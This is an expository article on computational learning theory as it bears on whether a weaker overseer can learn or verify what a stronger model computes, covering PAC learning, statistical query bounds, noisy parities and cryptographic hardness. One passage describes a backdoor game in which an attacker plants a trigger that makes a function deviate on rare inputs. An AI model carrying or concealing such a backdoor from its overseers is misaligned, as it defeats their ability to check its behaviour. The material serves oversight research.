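# Computational hardness and whether an overseer can learn or check what a stronger model has learned

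## What it means for an overseer to learn or check a function

Computational learning theory studies which rules an algorithm can find from data, and how much data and computing time it needs to find them. It is relevant to overseeing AI systems because oversight mostly relies on data. A person or a smaller program looks at what a trained system does on some inputs and judges whether it did the right thing. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ansh notes that modern machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the system they train, and expects this to work less and less well as systems overtake their labellers.

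The overseer is the party with less computing power, and the model is the trained system it supervises. The target function is either the input-output rule the model should compute or the one it does compute, which the overseer wants to know. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. They separate the problem of training a model to compute the function from the problem of checking that a trained model computes it. They write that most oversight research has worked on checking and largely ignored training.

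Suppose the model reads strings of 100 bits and answers 0 or 1. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode a secret set S of positions, and it answers 1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. A rule of this kind is a parity:

f(x) = (sum of x_i over all i in S) mod 2

Each subset of the 100 positions defines one parity, so there are 2^100 parities, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Anyone who knows S can compute f by hand, but someone who doesn't will see no trend in the answers, because flipping a bit reverses the answer if the bit is in S and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

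### Four tasks

Learning the whole function means producing S or another program that agrees with f on nearly all inputs. This is the most ambitious goal an overseer could attempt, and often more than the overseer needs.

Checking a proposed rule's accuracy takes far less work than learning the rule. The overseer takes a candidate, such as the parity of bits 3, 17 and 59, and compares it with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the target's values. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong candidate matches 20 uniformly random examples with a probability of about one in a million. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, treats this kind of estimate, from a small extra batch of examples, as a routine step for rules in general. For parities, though, an overseer that can recognise the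 secret set of positions S still learns almost nothing from a failed check about how close its guess was. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a guess with all but one of the positions right has zero correlation with the labels, the same as a guess with none right.

Checking a single answer is a separate task, in which the overseer must decide whether the model's bit is right for one particular string. A rule that is 99.9 per cent accurate on random strings cannot settle this, because the string may be one of the exceptions. For some functions, the model can supply evidence. Lechner and colleagues recall an example from earlier work on debate, in which the input is a logical formula and the question is whether some setting of its variables makes it true. The model can support a "yes" by giving such a setting, which the overseer substitutes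 into the formula to check. A "no" is harder to support, because nobody knows how to give a short proof for every formula that has no such setting. A parity bit comes with no evidence unless the model also reveals S.

The fourth task arises when the model follows the parity on all but a few strings, and the overseer wants to notice when an answer is one of the exceptions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a game. An attacker picks a function f from a known class and then receives a random input, the trigger. The attacker next picks a second function from the same class that differs from f on the trigger but agrees with it on all but a tiny share of inputs. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary random input or the second function and the trigger. The defender gets a full description of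 the function and has to work out which case it is. If the class contains only parities, the attacker has no valid second function to pick, because any two different parities disagree on half of all strings. The class must therefore also include parities with exceptions.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender who can learn a class of functions quickly can also win this game quickly, provided the altered share of inputs is small enough. The defender learns a fresh rule from the function's values on random inputs, which will rarely include altered ones, and checks whether the rule and the function agree on the suspect input. The converse fails, at least in a setting where every program can consult one shared random function. In that setting, they construct a class that nobody can learn quickly, but whose altered inputs a defender can still spot.

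### How much data determines a function

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, laid the basis for the definition of learning that the field now calls probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. The learner knows a concept class C, a set of functions that contains the target f, without knowing which member f is. It receives random inputs from some unknown distribution D, each with its label f(x). For any error ε and any failure probability δ it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule h such that

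Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D,

and it must manage this for every f in C and every D. The definition needs both allowances. A sample can be unrepresentative through bad luck, and a learner may never see the rarest inputs.

If computation is free, one strategy works for any finite class: go through C and output the first rule that fits all the examples. A rule with error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the rules in C shows that the strategy succeeds once

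m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |C| + ln(1/δ)).

For the 100-bit parities, ln |C| is about 69, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 740 examples are enough for any input distribution. If the strings are uniformly random, 107 examples are enough, because each one eliminates about half of the remaining wrong parities. After 107 examples, the probability that any of the roughly 10^30 wrong parities remains is below 1%.

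When a class is infinite, its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, can be used in place of the number of rules in it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, although there are infinitely many of them. Given two points, some interval picks out each subset of them, but with three points no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The 100-bit parities have VC dimension 100. They shatter the 100 strings that contain a single 1, because S can be chosen to hold exactly the positions whose string should get the label 1. They can't shatter a larger set, because no class C can shatter more than log₂ |C| inputs, which is 100 here. *Learnability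 and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proved that a class is learnable in principle exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that for a fixed ε and δ the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension.

So the number of examples needed to learn a function roughly matches the number of bits needed to write it down. Servedio concludes that even the class of all functions with reasonably small circuits needs only a reasonably small number of examples. If an overseer with plenty of labelled data cannot learn what a model of manageable size computes, a lack of information is unlikely to be the reason.

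### Enough data, too little computation

There is no further obstacle to learning a parity from clean labels. Each example gives a linear equation mod 2 in 100 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, finds S in about a million elementary steps.

If each label is flipped at random with a probability of 10 per cent, the data still determine S. With 400 examples, the true parity disagrees with about 40 labels and a wrong one with about 200, and the chance that any wrong parity disagrees with 60 or fewer is below one in 10^16. But elimination adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that the sum of s labels with noise rate η is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s. For 50 labels at 10 per cent noise, that probability exceeds one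 half by less than 0.00001. Trying every subset instead would take about 40,000 years on a machine that tests 10^18 subsets per second.

At 100 bits, an overseer can pick 100 independent examples, assume that none of their labels is wrong, solve for S, and test the result on the rest. This assumption holds about once in 38,000 attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily make. But the number of attempts grows steeply with the number of bits. With 1,000 bits and 25 per cent noise, the same method needs around 10^125 attempts, although fewer than 10,000 examples still determine S. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues reduces the running time from 2^n to 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor. That growth is still close to exponential, and the number of examples the algorithm needs grows on the same scale.

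Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. A PAC learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and if the rule it outputs also runs in polynomial time. Without the second condition, a learner could output the raw data with an instruction to search all subsets later. Because this standard describes how running time grows, it doesn't determine whether a problem is practical at a particular size. The noisy 100-bit problem is easy in practice, while an algorithm that takes n^20 steps is polynomial but too slow to use.

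Extra data can sometimes reduce the computation needed. Suppose the overseer knows that S has only k positions. About k log n clean examples then determine S, but the equations alone still have many solutions, and the fastest method that *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) cites for this case searches roughly as many possibilities as there are subsets of size k/2. With about n examples, the overseer can use elimination again. For noisy labels, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm finds a k-sparse parity in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, even with unlimited examples.

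### Worst case and average case

Proofs that a class has no efficient learner of any kind rely on unproved assumptions because, as Servedio explains, all reasonable classes would be efficiently learnable if P equalled NP. In that case, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, including finding a rule from such a class that fits the data.

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instance. P ≠ NP is an assumption about worst cases, and Servedio shows how it can limit a learner. One example is learning formulas that join three AND-clauses with ORs. A fast algorithm can turn any graph into a set of labelled examples that some such formula fits if and only if the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph can be coloured this way is NP-complete,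 so a fast learner that outputs formulas of this shape would solve a problem that most theorists believe has no fast solution. The difficulty comes from the required form of the output, because a learner that may instead write its answer as an AND of many three-way ORs learns the same functions in polynomial time.

The choice of task can matter as much. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) constructs a class of reward functions for which two queries identify the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find that action unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve. Finding a function in the same class of reward functions that fits given data takes only about n² steps.

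A problem is hard on average if fast algorithms fail on typical instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. This is a stronger property than worst-case hardness. One example is the conjecture that noisy parities are hard to learn for a randomly chosen S. Theorists use such assumptions to rule out efficient learners, whatever form their output takes. Average-case hardness is usually more relevant to oversight, because a worst-case theorem shows only that some hard instance exists, and training may never produce it. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems. If one appears to, they suggest, it has probably learned something about the instances that actually occur.

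Average-case conjectures are also easier to get wrong. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a close relative of noisy parity, in which each example gives the noisy parity of k randomly chosen bits of an n-bit secret. With unlimited computation, 2n examples are enough to distinguish this data from data with random labels, but it is still not known when a fast algorithm can do so. Bangachev shows that more cases can be solved quickly than was previously known, using a method based partly on Gaussian elimination. The paper also notes that a standard heuristic for predicting hardness, based on low-degree polynomials, classifies some cases as hard even though these simple methods solve them.

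### A class of functions, never a single one

Any single function that a small program computes has an efficient learner. For the parity of bits 3, 17 and 58, the learner is a program that ignores all data and prints "3, 17, 58". Such a learner also exists for the function inside a particular trained model, even if nobody knows which program it should print. Blumer and colleagues accordingly set aside a class with one member as trivial. A theorem that "no efficient learner exists" can only mean that no single efficient algorithm succeeds on every member of some class, or on most of them.

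The theorem therefore concerns what the overseer does not know. If the overseer learns from another source that S lies within the first ten positions, only 1,024 candidates remain and the noisy problem is trivial, even though the model has not changed. To apply a hardness result to a given model, one has to argue that the functions the overseer has not ruled out still include a hard class. A result close to one about a single function is possible when the learning algorithm cannot be tailored to its target. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) considers algorithms whose behaviour does not depend on a linear change of input coordinates. It shows that, for one natural class of targets, if such an algorithm learns one particular target, it learns nearly all of them.

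### What the overseer has to work with

Valiant's paper already distinguished two kinds of access: a routine that returns random examples, and an "oracle" that answers questions about inputs the learner chooses, which in practice might be a human expert or a database of past observations. An overseer that sees only averages over the examples, through what theorists call statistical queries, has less access than either provides. Being able to ask questions can make learning much easier than it is from random examples. No known method recovers a 1,000-bit parity from random examples with 25 per cent noise in any feasible time, but an overseer who can question a model that answers without noise can find S with 1,000 questions, one for each string with a single 1.

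An overseer with access to the model's weights can query the model on any input and also inspect the computation that produces each answer. An overseer may also get help from a party that it does not trust. A prover is a strong system that argues for a claim, for instance that a certain rule is nearly as accurate as any in its class, and the overseer acts as verifier by checking the argument. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and the overseer judges between them. These schemes rely on the hope, which Ansh also mentions, that verifying is generally easier than generating. Weak-to-strong training requires less of the overseer, which only supplies its own labels, mistakes included, and relies on the stronger model to generalise correctly from them.

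## Learning from averages over data: statistical query lower bounds

Many learning algorithms use data only through averages, such as the average error or average gradient. Michael Kearns defined a model of learning in which the learner gets only such averages. In this model, theorists can prove that some functions cannot be learned efficiently, without assuming that P differs from NP or that any cipher is secure.

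A statistical query has two parts: a function q, which takes an input and its label and returns a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance t. An oracle replies with some value v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ t,

where f is the target function and E is the average over the input distribution. Suppose q is 1 when the third bit matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. The reply then shows how well the third bit alone predicts the label. Any value within the tolerance is a valid reply, including the least helpful one. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, calls a statistical query (SQ) learner efficient if the number of queries, the time needed to evaluate each q, and 1/t all grow polynomially.

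*A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) describes the tolerance as roughly corresponding to the number of examples. An average over m examples typically differs from the true average by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. Anyone with enough random examples can therefore answer statistical queries, and every efficient SQ learner can be converted into an efficient PAC learner, even one that works when labels are randomly flipped.

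### Gradient descent as a series of queries

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, gets its information in much the same form. Let N(x) be the network's output on input x, and let ∇N(x) list how much that output changes with each weight. Training on squared error lowers the average of ½(y − N(x))², where y is the label. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, write the gradient of this average as

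E[N(x) ∇N(x)] − E[y ∇N(x)].

The first term contains no labels, so the learner can compute it without the oracle. For each weight, the second term is the average of the label times a known function of the input. Once the learner scales that function to lie between −1 and 1, this average is a statistical query whose tolerance accounts for sampling and rounding errors. One training step for a network with 10,000 weights therefore amounts to 10,000 queries.

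Theorists call a query correlational if it asks only for an average of this kind, E[y φ(x)]. When labels are +1 or −1 and the learner knows the input distribution, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones. Reyzin gives a short argument by Bshouty and Feldman, which rewrites any query function as

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first part has the same average for every target, and the second part is correlational. The equivalence fails if the learner must work for every input distribution or if the labels are real-valued.

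### Why averages hide a parity

For the proof, it helps to write bits and labels as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The parity of the positions in S is then a product:

χ_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S.

Suppose the input bits are uniformly random. If you multiply χ_S by the parity of a different set T, every position in both sets contributes x_i² = 1, which leaves a product over the positions in exactly one of the sets. Because S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and a product of independent random signs averages to zero. So any two different parities have zero correlation, while a parity multiplied by itself is always 1.

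There are 2^n parities on n bits, which is also the number of inputs, so they can serve as perpendicular axes for the space of all functions on n bits. Take any φ with values between −1 and 1. Its coordinate along the axis χ_S is the correlation c_S = E[φ(x) χ_S(x)], and Pythagoras's theorem gives

sum of c_S² over all S = E[φ(x)²] ≤ 1.

This is Parseval's identity, and it limits how many parities a single query can detect. If φ has a correlation greater than t in absolute value with m different parities, then m t² < 1, so m < 1/t².

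Suppose the oracle answers every correlational query with zero. (For a general query, it returns the average of the label-free part, which the learner could compute anyway.) Zero is a valid answer for every parity whose correlation with φ is at most t, so each answer rules out fewer than 1/t² candidates. As long as two candidates remain, the learner has to output the same rule for both. These two parities disagree on half of all strings, so the rule errs on at least a quarter of strings for one of them. A learner that starts with N candidates therefore needs more than (N − 1) t² queries to guarantee an error below a quarter.

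There are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose a secret set of six positions from 100 bits. At t = 0.01, each answer rules out fewer than 10,000 of these sets, so the learner needs at least about 119,000 queries. Estimating one average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. Gaussian elimination on noiseless labels needs only 107 examples, and in principle 37 are enough to identify the set with 99 per cent probability.

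A bound of 119,000 queries is too low to make learning impractical. A network with 10,000 weights exceeds it in 12 training steps, and a computer could test all 1.2 billion sets. The bound becomes prohibitive as the secret set grows. It is about 5 × 10^16 queries for 20 positions out of 100, and about 10^26 with no limit on the size of the set. A learner can use fewer queries if the answers are more precise, but more precise answers require more examples. The bound for six positions falls to a single query only when the tolerance shrinks to about 0.00003, which takes more than a billion examples.

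The proof assumes an oracle that always gives the least helpful valid answer, but the conclusion also holds for real averages, which aren't chosen to be unhelpful. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, use Parseval's identity to show that the squared correlation between a query and the target, averaged over N candidate parities, is at most 1/N. If the six positions are chosen at random, 1,000 queries at a tolerance of 0.01 therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one whose correlation is large enough to detect. Reyzin also reports a result by Yang for an oracle that returns the actual average of random samples. For all 2^n parities, it implies that the total number of examples must still grow in proportion to 2^n.

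### SQ dimension

The argument works for any class that contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. Suppose every pair of them has a correlation of at most ε. An argument by Szörényi, which Reyzin reproduces, then replaces Parseval's identity with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If A is the set of functions whose correlation with φ is at least t, the inequality gives

(|A| t)² ≤ |A| + |A|² ε, and so |A| ≤ 1/(t² − ε).

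The same limit holds for functions with correlations of −t or below. The argument works only if t² is larger than ε. At finer tolerances, a single query may detect a large share of the class.

The SQ dimension of a class, for a given input distribution, is the largest number M such that the class contains M functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/M in size. By a 1994 theorem, learning the class noticeably better than chance takes at least (M t² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance t. A rough converse also holds. If M is polynomial in n, the learner can query the target's correlation with each of the M functions. At least one correlation must exceed 1/M in size, since otherwise the target could be added to the collection and M would not be the largest such number.

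For the parities on n bits, M is 2^n while the VC dimension is only n, so a class that needs few examples can still need very many queries. Sherstov proved that M is at most exponential in the VC dimension, so this gap is the largest possible. Other classes can be hard because they contain parities. For example, a decision tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n bits, which is enough to make M grow faster than any polynomial in n.

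A low SQ dimension guarantees only some advantage over guessing. Reyzin gives the example of functions that output "true" if the first bit is 1 or if a secret parity is 1. Any two of these functions agree on about three quarters of all inputs, and always answering "true" is right equally often. Reaching 95 per cent accuracy requires learning the parity, which takes exponentially many queries. An overseer that learned from averages could match a model that had learned such a function on most inputs and make no further progress on the rest.

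### Functions of a few hidden directions

Parities on uniformly random bits are an artificial case. Recent work on neural network theory instead uses functions that take many real-valued inputs but depend on only a few hidden directions. In the simplest version, the single-index model, the input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers and the label is y = g(z), where z = w·x is the component of x along an unknown unit vector w. The learner has to find w. With unlimited computation, it can do so from a number of examples proportional to d.

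Hermite polynomials now play the role of the parities. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and any two have zero correlation when z is Gaussian. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 whose Hermite polynomial has a non-zero correlation with g. If r is the cosine of the angle between two hidden directions, the corresponding degree-k polynomials have a correlation of r^k. For random directions, r is about 1/√d in size, so the candidate targets have pairwise correlations of about d^(−k/2). By the elimination argument, a correlational learner with a reasonable number of queries then needs t² to be at most about d^(−k/2), which corresponds to d^(k/2) examples. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, that is a million examples.

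Correlational queries use the label only as a multiplier, whereas general queries can transform it first. If g(z) = z³ − 3z, the label has zero correlation with z, but the cube of the label does not, because E[(z³ − 3z)³ z] = 324. The learner can therefore cube the label and find w from a simple linear correlation. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*). For general queries, it replaces k in the bound. For both types of query, the bound never falls below d examples. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

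| g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples, correlational queries | Examples, general queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | 1 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10^8 | 10^4 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10^8 | 10^8 |

The information exponent limits gradient training on squared error, which produces correlational queries, only if each example is used once, though theorists at first took it to be the limit for gradient training. After one step on a batch, the weights depend on its labels, so a second gradient on the same batch contains higher powers of those labels. Reusing data in this way, or training with a different loss, avoids this limit. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a gradient-based method for training two-layer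 networks that matches the general SQ bound, up to logarithmic factors, for every generative exponent. In the paper's simulations with z² exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the bound predicts. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each example once needs more, about d^(k−1), where k is the information exponent.

A high generative exponent can overstate how hard a function is to learn. Defilippis and colleagues point out that functions with an exponent above 2 usually depend on exact cancellations, and that a small change to the function often makes it easy to learn. Parity-like functions are the main exception. The bounds also assume some randomness in the labels. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* that fragile algorithms can beat these bounds when labels contain no noise, much as Gaussian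 elimination does for parities.

When a function depends on several hidden directions, finding an easy one can help the learner find a hard one. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z_i is the component of the input along a different direction. The learner can find the first direction from the linear term. Once it knows z₁, the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, so it can find the second direction, and then the third in the same way. If the label is only the product of the three signs, there is no easy first step, and the function behaves like a sparse parity.

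Whether the task is feasible can also depend on how accurate the overseer needs to be. In *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that compute K linear scores of a d-dimensional input and output the class with the highest score. Linear programming learns these classifiers efficiently from clean labels. With random label noise, any SQ learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy has complexity d^Ω(K), so the exponent of d grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. If the learner may make a constant factor more errors than the best classifier, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm for which the exponent of d stays fixed as K grows, although its complexity still rises steeply with K.

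### Neural networks and state machines

Small neural networks can form a class that is hard to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment, gives a lower bound for learning networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs from correlational queries.

The hard networks in its proof have both positive and negative output weights, chosen so that most of the signal cancels. Several known algorithms succeed when the output weights are all non-negative. The bound covers only correlational queries because the outputs are real numbers, and a general query could return statistics that no squared-error gradient would supply.

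A target function can be hard to learn even when the learner knows its symmetries. Kiani and colleagues show that learning all yes-or-no functions on n bits that are unchanged by a group of symmetries takes at least 2^(n−1) t² / |G| queries, where |G| is the number of symmetries. For functions of 100 bits that ignore rotations of the string, |G| is 100, and at t = 0.01 the bound is about 6 × 10^23 queries. They also prove exponential bounds for graph neural networks, which ignore the order in which a graph's nodes are listed, even those with only one layer that passes information between nodes.

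Depth can make a network hard to learn even when nobody designed it to be. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies networks with random weights whose units output only signs. Each layer pushes different inputs closer to being perpendicular, so the output's correlation with any fixed function shrinks exponentially with depth. Once the depth grows faster than log n, no efficient SQ algorithm can learn such networks. Das and colleagues also trained other networks to imitate random ones, and success dropped sharply with depth. These results don't carry over directly to trained models, because their weights are not random.

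More recently, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a lower bound on the learner's size. It defines a network's effective width as the number of independent directions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden units, so near-duplicate units count once. The bound applies to learners whose first layer stays fixed for as long as every gradient reads as zero. Such a learner can succeed only if its initial effective width is at least on the order of M t²/n², where M is the SQ dimension. For k-sparse parities, the paper sharpens this to about n^(k−1) t², up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. Yet a network of width proportional to k can compute the parity once S is known. An overseer's network could therefore be wide enough to compute the function but too narrow to learn it by training.

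These bounds concern classes of functions, but a training method with enough symmetry allows a similar result for one fixed function. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) studies networks trained to compute this function, which is 0 if a number has a repeated prime factor, and otherwise 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The network receives the number either as remainders after division by many primes or as digits in a prime base. Standard fully connected networks with random starting weights treat certain rotated versions of the input alike, so if training fails on most rotated versions of the function, it must also fail on the original. Pozdnyakov proves that noisy gradient descent with polynomially many steps and polynomial precision almost never does noticeably better than always answering 0. The theorem doesn't cover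 a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits, though Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too.

Semiautomata are closer to step-by-step computation. A semiautomaton has N states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. In *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) proved the first SQ lower bound for learning them from random input strings, random starting states and the resulting final states. In their construction, each symbol either swaps two states or does nothing, and coin flips decide which. This gives N! machines, and any two of them, run on the same string of T symbols, end in the same state with a probability that differs from 1/N by at most (1 − 1/(2N))^T. With 10 states there are 3,628,800 machines, and after 295 symbols the difference is below one in 3.6 million. As N grows,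 an SQ learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial in N.

Earlier bounds for such machines relied on embedding a parity in them. Here the hardness comes from the transitions, which suggests that SQ hardness is not limited to parities. However, the learner sees only the final state, and the problem would be different if the learner also saw the intermediate states.

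### From the bounds to real training

Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds need no unproved assumption, but they cover only algorithms that work from approximate averages over the data. Gaussian elimination is not one of them, because it adds individual examples together and needs their exact labels. The heuristic based on low-degree polynomials offers little independent support, since *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) shows that it largely coincides with the SQ approach.

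Whether SGD counts as a statistical query algorithm depends on its batch size and gradient precision. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD on a neural network with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They choose the network's starting weights so that training carries out the steps of that algorithm. These weights do not depend on the target function, and the method still works with a limited amount of noise in the gradients. With a similar amount of noise, gradient descent on the full data cannot learn random parities from any starting weights.

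Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, locate the boundary more precisely, in terms of the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the gradient is rounded. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can learn whatever any learner can learn from random examples. If b is well above (log n)/ρ², SGD can learn no more than an SQ learner can. Neither theorem covers batch sizes between these limits.

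The proof for small batches shows how a learner can recover individual examples from averages. An average of yes-or-no values over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is below 1/(2b), the learner can round the answer to get an exact count. It can count the examples in a batch that begin with a certain string of bits, then extend the string, drawing a fresh batch each time, until exactly one example matches. Further queries on that same batch then give the rest of the example, bit by bit. Once the learner has recovered enough examples, it can run Gaussian elimination.

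The SQ bound often doesn't apply to ordinary training. If gradients are accurate to 24 binary digits, the small-batch condition holds for batches of up to about two million examples. With 8 binary digits, it holds only up to 31 examples, and the SQ bound applies only to batches well above 65,000, so a batch of 1,000 meets neither condition. In many realistic settings, then, the theorems don't rule out learning a parity by SGD.

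The positive results need a network designed to imitate another algorithm, and nobody sets up ordinary training that way, so they don't make it likely that ordinary training can learn parities. For networks with random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon show that the negative result for noisy full-data gradient descent extends to any typical parity, because random weights are not biased towards any particular set of positions. They conjecture that ordinary training also fails without the added noise, for any function that has almost no correlation with a randomly initialised network. The case for hardness for SGD as people use it rests partly on this conjecture and on experiments with sparse parities.

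The SQ bounds apply directly to an overseer that tries to copy a model's behaviour by gradient descent with large batches and coarsely rounded gradients. They leave open whether an overseer that can run any efficient algorithm could succeed with another method, as Gaussian elimination does for parities with noiseless labels. They also do not establish that noisy parities are hard for every efficient algorithm, which is a separate conjecture. In an example Reyzin describes, no efficient SQ learner can learn the parities that involve only the first log n · log log n bits, but the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman learns them efficiently even from noisy labels.

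## Functions no efficient learner can find: hardness from cryptography

Cryptographers try to build functions that no efficient algorithm can predict. This includes algorithms such as Gaussian elimination, which the statistical query bounds don't cover. A cipher is of little use if someone who has seen many of its outputs can guess the next one. Nobody has proved that any cipher is secure, so hardness results based on cryptography always rest on an assumption, but they apply to any efficient learner, however it uses its data.

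### Turning a learner into an attack

A pseudorandom function family contains one function F_K for each secret key K, and anyone with the key can compute F_K quickly. To define security, imagine a box that holds either F_K for a random key or a truly random function, whose output on each new input is a fresh coin flip and stays the same for repeated inputs. A distinguisher sends inputs to the box and guesses from the outputs which kind of function is inside. The family is secure if no polynomial-time distinguisher beats random guessing by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the key length.

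Now suppose an efficient learner, given random examples of F_K, finds a rule that is right on 55 per cent of inputs. A distinguisher can collect examples from the box, run the learner on them, and test the resulting rule on 4,000 fresh inputs. If the box holds F_K, the rule gets about 2,200 of them right. If the box holds a random function, the examples carry no information about the fresh answers, so any rule gets about 2,000 right. A distinguisher that answers "F_K" whenever the score exceeds 2,100 is wrong less than once in 1,000 runs, so it breaks the family. If the family is secure, therefore, no efficient learner can do noticeably better on it than a coin flip.

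Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions limit learning in this way, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. The argument applies to typical keys and to rules of any form. It still works if the learner picks its own inputs, because the distinguisher can pick them too. A learner with unlimited computation would need little data. With 128-bit keys there are 2^128 candidate functions, so by the counting bound for finite classes, about 930 examples would be enough for 90 per cent accuracy.

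Any class of models that can compute a secure pseudorandom function is therefore hard to learn. Very simple models may be unable to compute one. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) describes the minimum circuit depth needed to compute such a function as a longstanding open question. To show that simpler classes are hard to learn, researchers usually start from a more specific problem whose secret rule a simple model can express.

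### Noisy linear equations

One such problem is learning parity with noise (LPN). The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a random secret parity when noise flips each label with a fixed probability below one half. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) describes Lyubashevsky's variant of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which uses only n^(1+ε) examples, for any fixed ε > 0, but takes 2^O(n/log log n) steps instead of 2^O(n/log n).

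Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with remainders modulo a number q. The learner receives random vectors a, each with a value

b = a·s + e (mod q),

where s is a secret vector and e is a small random error. Take q = 97, s = (5, 40, 12) and a = (10, 3, 50). The product a·s is 770, which leaves remainder 91, and an error of 2 turns this into b = 93. Elimination fails here as it does for noisy parities, because the errors soon spread over the whole range from 0 to q − 1 and drown out the signal. In the decision version of the problem, the task is only to tell such data from data in which b is uniformly random.

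Cryptographers trust LWE partly because of its link to lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the shortest vector problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector. Lin and Vasudevan recount that Regev showed an efficient LWE algorithm would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Brakerski and others later found a classical version of the reduction for moduli q polynomial in n. So for suitable error sizes, random LWE instances are hard if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, a kind of support that most average-case assumptions lack.

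### Factoring, automata and halfspaces

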